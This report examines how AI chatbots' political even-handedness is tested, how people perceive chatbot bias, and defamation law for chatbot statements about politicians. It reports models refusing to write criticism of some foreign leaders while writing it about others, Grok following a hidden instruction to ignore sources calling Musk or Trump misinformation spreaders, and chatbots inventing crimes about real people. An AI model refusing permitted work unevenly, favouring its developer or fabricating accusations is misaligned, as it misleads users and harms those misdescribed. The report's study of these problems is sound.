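Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests for help with the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic health care policy and one about Republican health care policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and includes requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model scores lower if it gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other bullet points.

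Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. It used Claude as the grader, which could have favored its own models, but the grader rated two competitors above Claude and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs of answers. Two human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. However, AI graders can agree because they share a slant, and they can also make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

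Scores have risen since. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and said that three outside organisations were reviewing how its models handle political conversations and free expression. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October the score for the 5.5 models had reached 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run website also tested two Claude models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and an outside AI judge rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. Even if the judge was right every time, 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, so such a small test can't confirm or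 refute the 99%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 100 topics, each with five questions ranging from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 models did about 30% better than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

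OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate among political answers would be more informative. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's figure would mean that fewer than one political answer in 500 showed signs of bias, which is still impressive. But the overall rate could be this low even if ChatGPT were often biased on a rare type of question. If one answer in 20,000 concerned a named politician's honesty, every one of those answers could be biased and the overall rate could still be under 0.01%.

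Both companies' tests mainly cover topics and political positions, where a fair answer usually treats the two sides similarly. Neither company designed its test to assess judgements of people, and such a test only makes sense for people whose records match. Suppose a developer reused the paired prompts to ask about two senators, one with 38 of 40 checked statements found false and the other with 2 of 40. A grader looking for equal depth and equally strong evidence would reward false balance.

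OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation because finding and choosing sources involves separate systems. That was a reasonable way to isolate the model's own behaviour, but a chatbot describing a senator's record will depend heavily on search, which could turn up more of one party's mistakes even if the chatbot is polite about both parties.

Researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and compared about 148,000 answers with the positions of the Swedish parliamentary parties (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). The models favoured no single party and mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, though Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. This test also measures political positions, so a chatbot in the exact centre of Swedish politics could still be unfair about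 whether a particular party leader tells the truth.

### Refusing to criticise some leaders

One 2026 study involved named people, though it asked models to criticise them rather than judge their honesty. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what users may post, tested models from five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on requests for material criticising political leaders and governments. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader.

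Developers may have had reasons for some of these refusals, such as concern for users in countries where insulting the king is a crime. But the models gave more protection to leaders whose countries' laws already protect them from criticism, and nothing about the leaders' honesty or performance explains the difference. A model that described the false statements of an American president but declined to do the same for a Saudi prince would make the prince look better. Comparing only the model's answers would miss this, so a test of how a model assesses people has to count refusals too.

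### Partiality to the developer

In February 2025, people asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. In the reasoning it displayed before its answer, they saw a reference to an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk, who owns xAI, was working for Trump's administration at the time. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

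That explanation may be true, but it means that one employee could change how Grok judged the company's owner, and that users found the change before the company did. They could find it only because Grok displayed its reasoning and would reveal its instructions. If xAI had trained the same preference into the model, there would have been no written instruction for users to find.

Without such an instruction, Grok has often named Musk himself as a leading spreader of misinformation. This is decent evidence that xAI hadn't managed to protect him, and some people cite it as proof that the chatbot is independent of its owner, but it doesn't show that the verdict was right. Who spreads the most misinformation depends mainly on reach. Someone with 200 million followers who posts one false claim may mislead more people than an obscure account that posts nothing but false claims. Grok may also have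 been repeating what news articles say about Musk, in which case its rating reflected his reputation rather than a check of his statements. Later that year, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, which gave users less reason to trust its independence.

Every AI company has this conflict of interest. Users can ask ChatGPT about Sam Altman's honesty and Claude about Dario Amodei's, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have critics, competitors and regulators whom their chatbots may also have to assess. Ordinary swap tests with invented names wouldn't have caught Grok's instruction, because it applied to two particular men.

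A better test is to have each company's model rate the heads of all the companies on the same evidence. Suppose company A's model gives A's head 80 out of 100 and B's head 60, while company B's model gives them 65 and 75. A's model rates A's head 20 points higher and B's model rates B's head 10 points higher, so the models differ by 30 points on how the two executives compare. That difference can't come from the executives' records, because both models used the same evidence. The scores don't show whether one model is biased or both are, but adding models from companies that employ neither executive would help to settle that.

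### A test plan for assessments of people

A developer that wants its chatbot to describe politicians' records, and has to show that it treats them alike, should start with matched records under invented names. It could write 300 fictional records like Senator Harrow's, each with a list of checked statements, dates, sources and corrections, and present every record once as a Democrat's, once as a Republican's and once with no party. The statements should be ones that a politician of either party could plausibly make. Otherwise the model may react to the mismatch between the statement and the party, as happened with the supposed Chinese supporter of Taiwan.

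The graders should then compare what the answers contain. If Harrow's record includes 14 false statements and two corrections, they should check that all three versions report 14 and mention both corrections. A chatbot that mentioned corrections for 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans would be unfair even if all its numbers were right. The test should also use the safeguards from the study of jobs. Some records should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the senator's favourite season, to measure background noise. Others should contain ten extra false statements, to check that the test can detect a real difference. Before running the test, the developer should publish how large a difference would count as a failure.

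Tests with invented politicians can't show what a model has learned about real ones, so the plan also needs tests with real names. These would give the model the same claim and evidence each time and change only the politician credited with the claim. They should be run with both strong and weak evidence. The answers should hardly change with the name when the evidence is strong, but some change is acceptable when it is weak, since politicians' track records differ. These prompts would credit real people with things they never said, so the developer should use harmless claims and keep the transcripts from being mistaken for quotations. The names should include politicians who have criticized the developer, as well as its own executives.

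The developer has to run each prompt many times, in random order and on different days. Suppose a verdict changes in 4% of cases when the developer repeats an identical prompt, and in 5% when the party changes as well. Then most of the changes have little to do with party. Their direction matters as much as their number, because they are bias if nearly all of them hurt one party and noise if they favour each party equally often. The developer should test the product that people use, with its search tool and current instructions, and repeat the test regularly, because Vasilyev's month of data shows how quickly a service can change.

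Refusal rates should be equal for politicians with equal records. A test with about 70 requests for each party would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as 14% against 34%, but a gap of 4% against 6% would take about 1,900 requests for each party. Millions of users could encounter even the smaller gap, so the larger test is worth running. Graders should also count answers that appear to comply but have no substance, like ChatGPT's early replies about three presidents.

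A model can pass all of these tests and still be less accurate about one party, so the plan also has to compare its ratings with later evidence. The developer would draw recent statements at random, record the model's probability that each one is true, and wait for official figures, court records or released documents to show whether it was. Suppose the model gave about 70% to 200 statements from each party, and 140 of the Democrats' statements but 160 of the Republicans' turned out to be true. Its estimates would be accurate for the Democrats and too low for the Republicans, by a margin just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. This test is slow and can't cover statements that no evidence ever settles, but it is the only part of the plan that compares the model's ratings with what happened instead of with another opinion.

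People from several parties should grade the written answers alongside any AI graders. The developer would give them two descriptions of the same record, one written about a Democrat and one about a Republican, with names and parties removed, and ask which sounds harsher. If the chatbot treats the parties alike, graders would pick the Republican version about half the time. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If Democratic and Republican graders both picked the Republican version 60% of the time, their politics would be hard to blame. The developer could then restore the labels and have new graders from the same parties judge the pairs. Any change in the answers would come from the labels and would show how much knowing whose record it is affects the bias people see.

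## Whether people accept ratings they see as biased

A chatbot could pass every test of equal treatment and still convince only one side. Suppose it correctly reports that 38 of one senator's 40 checked statements were false, compared with 2 of 40 for her rival. The rival's supporters will probably think the answer is fair, and many of the senator's supporters will think the chatbot is biased against her. This is *perceived bias*, the slant an audience sees in a verdict, whether or not the verdict is slanted.

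### What Americans think of fact-checkers

In early 2019, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told Pew that fact-checkers generally lean towards one side, as Walker and Gottfried (2019) reported in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*. Even more, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats, said the same of news organisations.

Those figures are nearly eight years old. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC asked 1,036 American adults in July and August what makes them likely to consider information factual, though it didn't ask about fact-checkers. Only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI bot had verified it, the lowest figure for any of the 12 reasons offered. The figure was 17% for verification by the media, 49% for verification by scientists, and 60% for a basis in data.

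The same poll suggests that voters could use some help. Only 25% found it easy to know whether candidates in the midterms were telling the truth, down from 36% before the 2024 election. But about two-thirds of Republicans already thought the Democratic Party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and nearly three-quarters of Democrats thought the same of Republican messages. Someone who believes this may distrust even a table that rates the two parties as equally truthful.

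People who think fact-checkers are biased may still support using them. In a survey that its researchers described in The Hill, 63% of Republicans supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had found false. But enthusiasm for policing false information has faded in both parties, according to Axios' *America's fact fight fades* (2025).

Labels also influence people who distrust the labeller. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment by Cameron Martel and David Rand with more than 14,000 Americans. Fact-checkers' warnings cut the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25% overall, and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

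Support for fact-checking may depend on whose statements are checked. *Does the public support fact-checking social media?* (2020) found that most Republicans supported social media companies' fact-checking of politicians in general, but not of Donald Trump. Trump is an unusual case, and the survey is old. Still, ratings of individuals always name the person rated, so support for fact-checking in general may overstate how well people would receive them.

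Perceived bias can also end a fact-checking programme regardless of its accuracy. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its American fact-checkers, calling them "too politically biased". PolitiFact was one of them, and its editor disputed his description in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact* (Sanders, 2025). Meta chose to replace them with a system like X's Community Notes. But Community Notes also flags Republicans more often, as Indicator pointed out, so the change was unlikely to satisfy people who objected to the fact-checkers' results.

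### Asking users to judge the slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived bias in AI models. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, in which respondents compared answers head to head.

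*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. Users perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. Users' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

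The models from Elon Musk's xAI ranked second for left-leaning slant, even though Musk has campaigned against "woke" AI. Hall reported in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok ranked first when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Users apparently judged the answers themselves, since they couldn't have relied on the company's reputation without knowing which model wrote each one.

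The researchers also told models to be neutral. Users found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more willing to use the models that wrote them. Perceived slant changed most among Republicans. The neutral answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and one from a Google model gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty.

A neutral answer suits a question about the death penalty, which is largely a matter of values. But if a user asked about Senator Harrow, who had 40 statements checked and 14 found false, a model given the same instruction might answer as vaguely as early ChatGPT did about three presidents. Readers might well prefer that answer even though they would learn less from it.

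### Why perceived bias is not a measure of accuracy

In the earlier example, one senator had 38 false statements and her rival had two. Suppose 100 supporters of each read the accurate answer, and 70 of the senator's supporters and 10 of her rival's call it biased. The developer then changes the answer to say that both senators have made some false statements, and 25 people on each side complain. Complaints have fallen from 80 to 50, but the answer no longer shows that one senator had 19 times as many false statements as the other.

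An answer can also be wrong without seeming biased. If a chatbot attributes a true statement to the wrong senator, readers in both parties may find the answer fair because they don't know about the mistake.

Hall acknowledged to Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. He also said users might see bias in a chatbot that simply promised to stick to the facts.

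Perceived bias still matters, because people learn less from a source they think is against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on at least one of six topics. One topic was whether tax cuts pay for themselves, which is close to the claim Senator Harrow keeps making. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful.

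Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the stronger one. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the stronger one.

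A message that mentioned bias without specifying its direction did less damage, so people seem to have reacted more to the thought of a partisan opponent than to that of an imperfect machine. People who saw the strong warning kept listening, and they wrote and argued more. The effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

ChatGPT, using the now-old GPT-4.1, still changed many minds after the strongest warning. But the result gives a politician with a bad rating an obvious defence. Without refuting any of the 14 findings, Harrow can tell her supporters that the chatbot works for the other party, and it will probably persuade fewer of them. The experiment used a single message, so it doesn't show what months of such accusations would do.

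*Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) surveyed 1,010 American social media users about ten possible measures against misinformation. How fair a measure seemed predicted support for it better than how effective or intrusive it seemed.

### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested fact-checks from chatbots that lean the other way politically from the user. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as Mother Jones and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets such as Breitbart. Both were also supposed to cite a fact-checking site where possible.

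The two experiments had 705 participants, all American. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one. The average changes in trust were:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
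|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Participants believed the chatbots' ratings whether or not the ratings were correct. Trust in a true headline fell about as much when a chatbot wrongly rated it false as it rose when a chatbot correctly rated it true. The chatbots rated most headlines correctly, so the overall effect was good, but readers' scepticism does little to protect a person whose true statement is wrongly rated false.

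An honest fact-checker often has to rate claims "unverifiable." In the first experiment, that verdict reduced trust in true headlines about two-thirds as much as a mistaken "false" did. In the second, trust rose slightly instead, and not all of these changes were statistically significant. If the first result holds more generally, a whistleblower could lose credibility because a chatbot correctly said that it couldn't check their claim.

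Political distance between participants and the chatbot mattered little. He and colleagues measured it as the gap between where participants placed themselves and the chatbot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. This gap made no difference to how much people's trust in false headlines fell. It mattered mainly for true headlines that were politically uncomfortable for the reader, which gained less trust when the chatbot seemed politically distant than when it seemed moderately close. An opposing chatbot may therefore have the most trouble convincing people that the other side told the truth.

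This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but the experiments differed in two important ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, while the study by He and colleagues showed people which outlets each chatbot used and let them draw their own conclusions. The chatbots in that study also gave sources for a specific headline, whereas ChatGPT in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment argued against a belief that participants already held. People may accept a sourced correction from an opponent more easily than an attempt to convert them.

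Every participant in the experiments consulted a chatbot before the second rating, so some of the change may have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The chatbots' mistakes also weren't randomly assigned, so the headlines they got wrong may have been unusual in ways that affected how people reacted.

When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This is consistent with behaviour on X, where Republicans favour Grok and respond to its fact-checks differently from Democrats.

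### Two other experiments on AI labels

The older experiment by DeVerna and colleagues had more discouraging results, but it used ChatGPT 3.5 without web search. The model correctly identified 18 of 20 false headlines but only 3 of 20 true ones. It labeled 4 of the true headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other 13.

ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't make the 2,159 participants significantly better or worse on average at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people improved the same measure by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT called true headlines false, belief in them fell by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about false headlines, belief in them rose by 9 points. Modern chatbots make far fewer such mistakes, so the average result is mostly out of date, but the finding that people follow a chatbot's mistakes has held up.

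Isolde Hegemann, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, studied how Republicans respond to AI labels on false statements by their own side. In September 2025, she showed 1,450 Republicans an imitation social media feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Trump. Her report, *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, compares labels credited to fact-checkers, other users and AI.

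Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the false posts that had no label. Taken together, the labels lowered this by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels lowered it by 1.3 points more than fact-checkers' labels did, and by about as much as labels from other users. The fact-checkers' labels had no statistically significant effect in the main analysis.

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives. That is plausible, but Hegemann didn't test it, and the differences in engagement are small. A 1.3-point gap means 13 fewer interactions for every 1,000 views of a false post. Her measure of engagement also includes comments, even those saying the post is wrong.

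Her result seems at odds with an AP-NORC poll in which only 9% of Americans said AI verification would make them very likely to consider something factual. People may underestimate how much a label influences them, or a few may change their behaviour while most ignore it.

### From headlines to people

All these experiments tested reactions to headlines, statements or arguments about policy. None tested how voters react to a politician's score, so they don't show whether a scorecard would change anyone's opinion of the politician.

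People may react differently to a truthfulness score than to a fact-check. A Republican can accept that one of Trump's statistics is wrong without thinking any less of him, but accepting a low score for his truthfulness would mean thinking less of him. Voters may agree that a senator is careless with facts and vote for her anyway, because they care more about abortion or taxes. A score also gives a sceptical reader less to examine than a fact-check does.

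A score could also have more influence than any single fact-check. People forget individual corrections, but a number shown beside a senator's name every time she speaks would be harder to forget.

An experiment could show which of these effects is larger. Researchers would randomly give voters Harrow's score, a description of her record, one fact-check or nothing, and present her as a Republican to half of each group and a Democrat to the other half. The voters would then guess how many of her next ten budget statements will be accurate, say whether the source was fair, and say how they would vote. The guesses matter most because they would show whether the score informs voters. If voters like Harrow less after seeing it but judge her budget claims no more accurately, it has only damaged her reputation.

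### Adjusting the answer or showing the working

If one party thinks a chatbot is biased, its developer can change the answers until both sides find them fair, or keep the answers and explain the evidence better.

The argument for listening to users is partly about legitimacy. Hall objects to Anthropic and OpenAI using their own models to grade political bias, and says that AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are slanted. He wants companies to consult the public instead. He also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks to answers they saw as unslanted, so companies may be able to please both sides without flattering either.

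Hall wants chatbots to lay out competing views on questions of values but to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, whatever users think of it. His example of misplaced neutrality is a Gemini answer from February 2024, which declined to say whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more.

Adjusting factual answers in response to complaints would also reward whoever complained most. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, short warnings made both Republicans and Democrats more likely to see ChatGPT as biased against them. A party could create the same impression by campaigning against a chatbot, wait for the developer to soften the chatbot's answers about the party's politicians, and then complain about whatever criticism remained. The other party would soon learn to do this too.

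Explaining how a rating was reached avoids this problem, and people say they want such explanations. In the AP-NORC poll, 71% said that an explanation of how information was gathered is very or extremely important to whether they consider it factual. Only 21% said the same about whether they agree with the information. People may understate how much agreement influences them, but the 71% figure still gives developers a reason to publish their methods.

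Evidence won't settle every dispute, because people disagree about which sources to believe. YouGov (2026) found persistent partisan divides in trust in news outlets. Official data may not help much either. After the presidency changed hands, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information about the government fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. If a chatbot had cited an agency's deficit figures, mainly Republicans would probably have doubted them in 2024, and most Democrats and about half of Republicans in 2026.

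Hall has mentioned a third option, in which companies offer several chatbots with different political outlooks. Users would feel less coerced, and no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. He worries, reasonably, that people would only hear what they already believe. Two voters could also get different ratings for the same senator, which is the same drawback as letting users choose the sources.

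Developers can do a lot to earn trust without changing any verdict. They can drop sarcastic wording, report corrections as prominently as errors, and link to a transcript and the original data as well as to a newspaper. They can also ask panels of ordinary citizens to review disputed cases. According to Glauser, Martel and colleagues found that people could trust such panels as much as experts, or more, if the panels were large, discussed the case and had equal numbers from each party. If Harrow's supporters complain that the chatbot has treated her unfairly, a panel like this could compare the disputed findings with the evidence. The developer should correct any mistakes the panel finds and leave the other findings alone, even if complaints continue.

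## Defamation and other legal exposure

A politician who thinks a chatbot has wrongly called her untruthful can sue the company behind it for defamation, the legal claim for false statements that damage someone's reputation. Her chances in an American court would depend heavily on the form of the chatbot's answer, because judges treat a score, an accusation of lying and a count of fact-checks differently.

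### What the person has to prove

American defamation law varies by state. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling about false statements by Google's AI, Adams (2026) lists five elements of defamation in that state. The statement must be defamatory, it must refer to the plaintiff, and the defendant must have published it to a third party. That third party must understand its defamatory character, and the plaintiff must suffer an injury. Telling one other person counts as publication, so Senator Harrow may have a claim over a false answer about herself if even one voter sees it, but not if she alone does.

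The statement also has to be false. In Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps (1986), the Supreme Court held that people who sue a newspaper over a statement on a matter of public concern have to prove that it was false.

Under New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), public officials who sue over a falsehood about their official conduct must also show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures. The term does not refer to spite. Reckless disregard means publishing despite serious doubts about the statement's truth, so failing to check is not enough to prove it. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than in most civil cases. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable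 care.

Suppose a chatbot tells 100,000 voters that Harrow, a candidate, has a perjury conviction, because a court database confused her with someone else. If nobody at the company had reason to doubt the database, she would lose her defamation suit, even though the statement is false and may have made her lose an election. A schoolteacher who was the subject of the same false claim could win by showing that a careful company would have compared dates of birth.

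### Opinions that imply facts

Nobody can prove an opinion false if it contains no facts, so the line between fact and opinion matters greatly for ratings. The leading case, Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), concerned an accusation of lying. After a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio, a newspaper columnist wrote that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath at a hearing. The Ohio courts treated the column as opinion and threw out Milkovich's claim.

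The Supreme Court disagreed. A court could investigate whether Milkovich had lied under oath by comparing his testimony with other evidence. The justices refused to exempt a statement just because its author calls it an opinion. Saying "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as saying "John Jones is a liar," since it still implies that the speaker knows of some untruth Jones told. A statement is *protected opinion*, and so cannot be defamatory, if it neither asserts nor implies a provably false fact. Exaggeration that no reasonable person would take literally is also protected.

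Lower courts have added protection for speakers who state the facts behind an opinion, such as an opinion about a person's record, because readers can see that the conclusion is only the speaker's interpretation of those facts. In Standing Committee v. Yagman (1995), the federal appeals court for the western states held that such an opinion is punishable only if the stated facts are themselves false and damaging. The Supreme Court warned in Milkovich that incomplete facts can also mislead.

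### Four answers about Senator Harrow

The answer "Senator Harrow scores 34 out of 100" would be hard to sue over. To prove that 34 is false, Harrow would need a correct score to compare it with, and none exists because different formulas give different scores for the same 40 statements. This arbitrariness also makes the score a poor measure of truthfulness.

Browne v. Avvo (2007) is the nearest precedent. The website Avvo rated lawyers from 1 to 10, and two Seattle lawyers sued over its ratings. A federal judge dismissed the challenge to the ratings because they depended on how much weight Avvo chose to give factors such as experience and disciplinary history, and a reasonable reader would recognise this as a judgement. But he also remarked that the lawsuit had drawn attention to how ludicrous the rating of lawyers had become. A federal appeals court had reasoned similarly about safety ratings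 of charter airlines in Aviation Charter v. Aviation Research Group (2005). The data were partly verifiable, but the company's interpretation of them was subjective.

Neither case concerned honesty. A truthfulness score of 3 out of 100 is closer to an accusation of lying than a low mark for legal skill is, and no American court appears to have ruled on such a score. A developer would also lose much of the protection by presenting the number as a fact, as in "Only 34% of her statements are true." That claim would be unsupported, since nobody has checked all her statements. Forethought advises presenting a rating only as the output of a published method, which fits the reasoning in Browne.

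Saying "Senator Harrow is a liar" is riskier. Courts often excuse the word in a heated political argument, where listeners expect insults. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Stormy Daniels's suit against Donald Trump over a tweet that called her account "a total con job". A chatbot's maker would have trouble using that defense, because the chatbot answers calmly and users ask it for information. Calling Harrow a liar also implies that the company knows she didn't believe what she said, and fact-checks alone can't establish that.

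The same accusation is safer when the chatbot states its basis. It could list the times Harrow repeated her claim about the 2023 tax cut after official figures had contradicted it, and add that this looks like lying. Readers can then accept the history but reject the inference, perhaps because they distrust the figures. Harrow would also have to show that someone at the company doubted the accusation, which would be difficult given that record. It would still be wiser to leave out the word "lying", because readers learn just as much without it.

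The third answer, "Fact-checkers rated 14 of Harrow's 40 checked claims false," is a factual statement, and it is safe because it is accurate. A small error wouldn't matter much, since American courts ask whether the gist is true. Saying 14 when the count was 13 would hardly change anyone's opinion of her, but saying 34 would.

Attributing the verdicts to fact-checkers is only a partial defence. In general, someone who repeats a libel is as responsible for it as the person who started it, so naming the source of a false accusation doesn't by itself protect the company behind a chatbot from liability. But fact-checkers' verdicts have held up well in court. John Stossel, a television journalist, sued Meta and its fact-checkers over labels that called one of his climate videos "missing context" and another "partly false". A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2022, reasoning that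 calling the process a fact-check does not turn an assessment into a statement of objective fact.

In Owens v. Lead Stories, the political commentator Candace Owens sued two fact-checking publishers over articles about her COVID-19 posts, including one labeled "Hoax Alert". Although she complained mainly of lost business on Facebook, the Delaware Superior Court applied the First Amendment's limits on defamation claims and dismissed the case in 2021, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed in 2022. Readers could see the reasons for the labels in the articles. A system that shows "14 of 40" with links lets its readers do the same.

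The fourth answer is the most dangerous. Suppose a chatbot says that Harrow falsely claimed in 2021 to have served in Iraq. If she never said it, the chatbot has invented the false statement it attributes to her. Anyone can check the answer against her speeches, so it isn't opinion. Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991) recognises that an invented quotation can injure a person by attributing a false claim to them, or by making them sound like someone who would say such a thing.

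Robby Starbuck, the plaintiff in the Delaware case, alleges something very similar. Adams lists, among other outputs, one saying that Starbuck had falsely claimed to be a military veteran. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two other American suits over a subtler error, in which the plaintiffs say that AI summaries of real published documents overstated the allegations in them. A system that describes politicians' records would constantly risk the same error, for example by turning a "half true" into a "false".

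Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. A service that described 40 statements by each of the 535 members of Congress would cover 21,400 statements. If it invented or seriously misreported one in 200, it would publish about 107 false accusations. Checking each sentence against its source before publication would remove most of them. Disclosing the scoring formula would not protect the developer from liability for any that were published.

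### The lawsuits so far

| Case | What the AI allegedly said | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss in July 2026, with no finding of liability |
| Keene v. Google, federal court in Illinois | An author was serving life for murder | Part of the case survived in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October |
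| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | Federal judge returned it to state court in January 2026 |

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT wrongly said the suit accused Mark Walters, who hosts a radio programme about gun rights, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl was suspicious from the start and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made the accusation up. OpenAI won on three separate grounds: no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

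This was close to the weakest possible case, since the only known reader didn't believe the accusation. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the ruling therefore gives limited guidance about when AI companies might be liable.

According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck campaigns against companies' diversity programmes and had already sued Meta over its chatbot and settled. Adams lists 22 outputs by Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting, and some involve an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google didn't contend that any of them were true.

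Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations for the purpose of the ruling and asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't rely on the system's output while claiming that it habitually fabricates. Adams accepted the number for the ruling because it might be true. But a chatbot doesn't ordinarily have access to its conversations with other people, so it could easily have made up the number, and Starbuck will need better evidence at trial.

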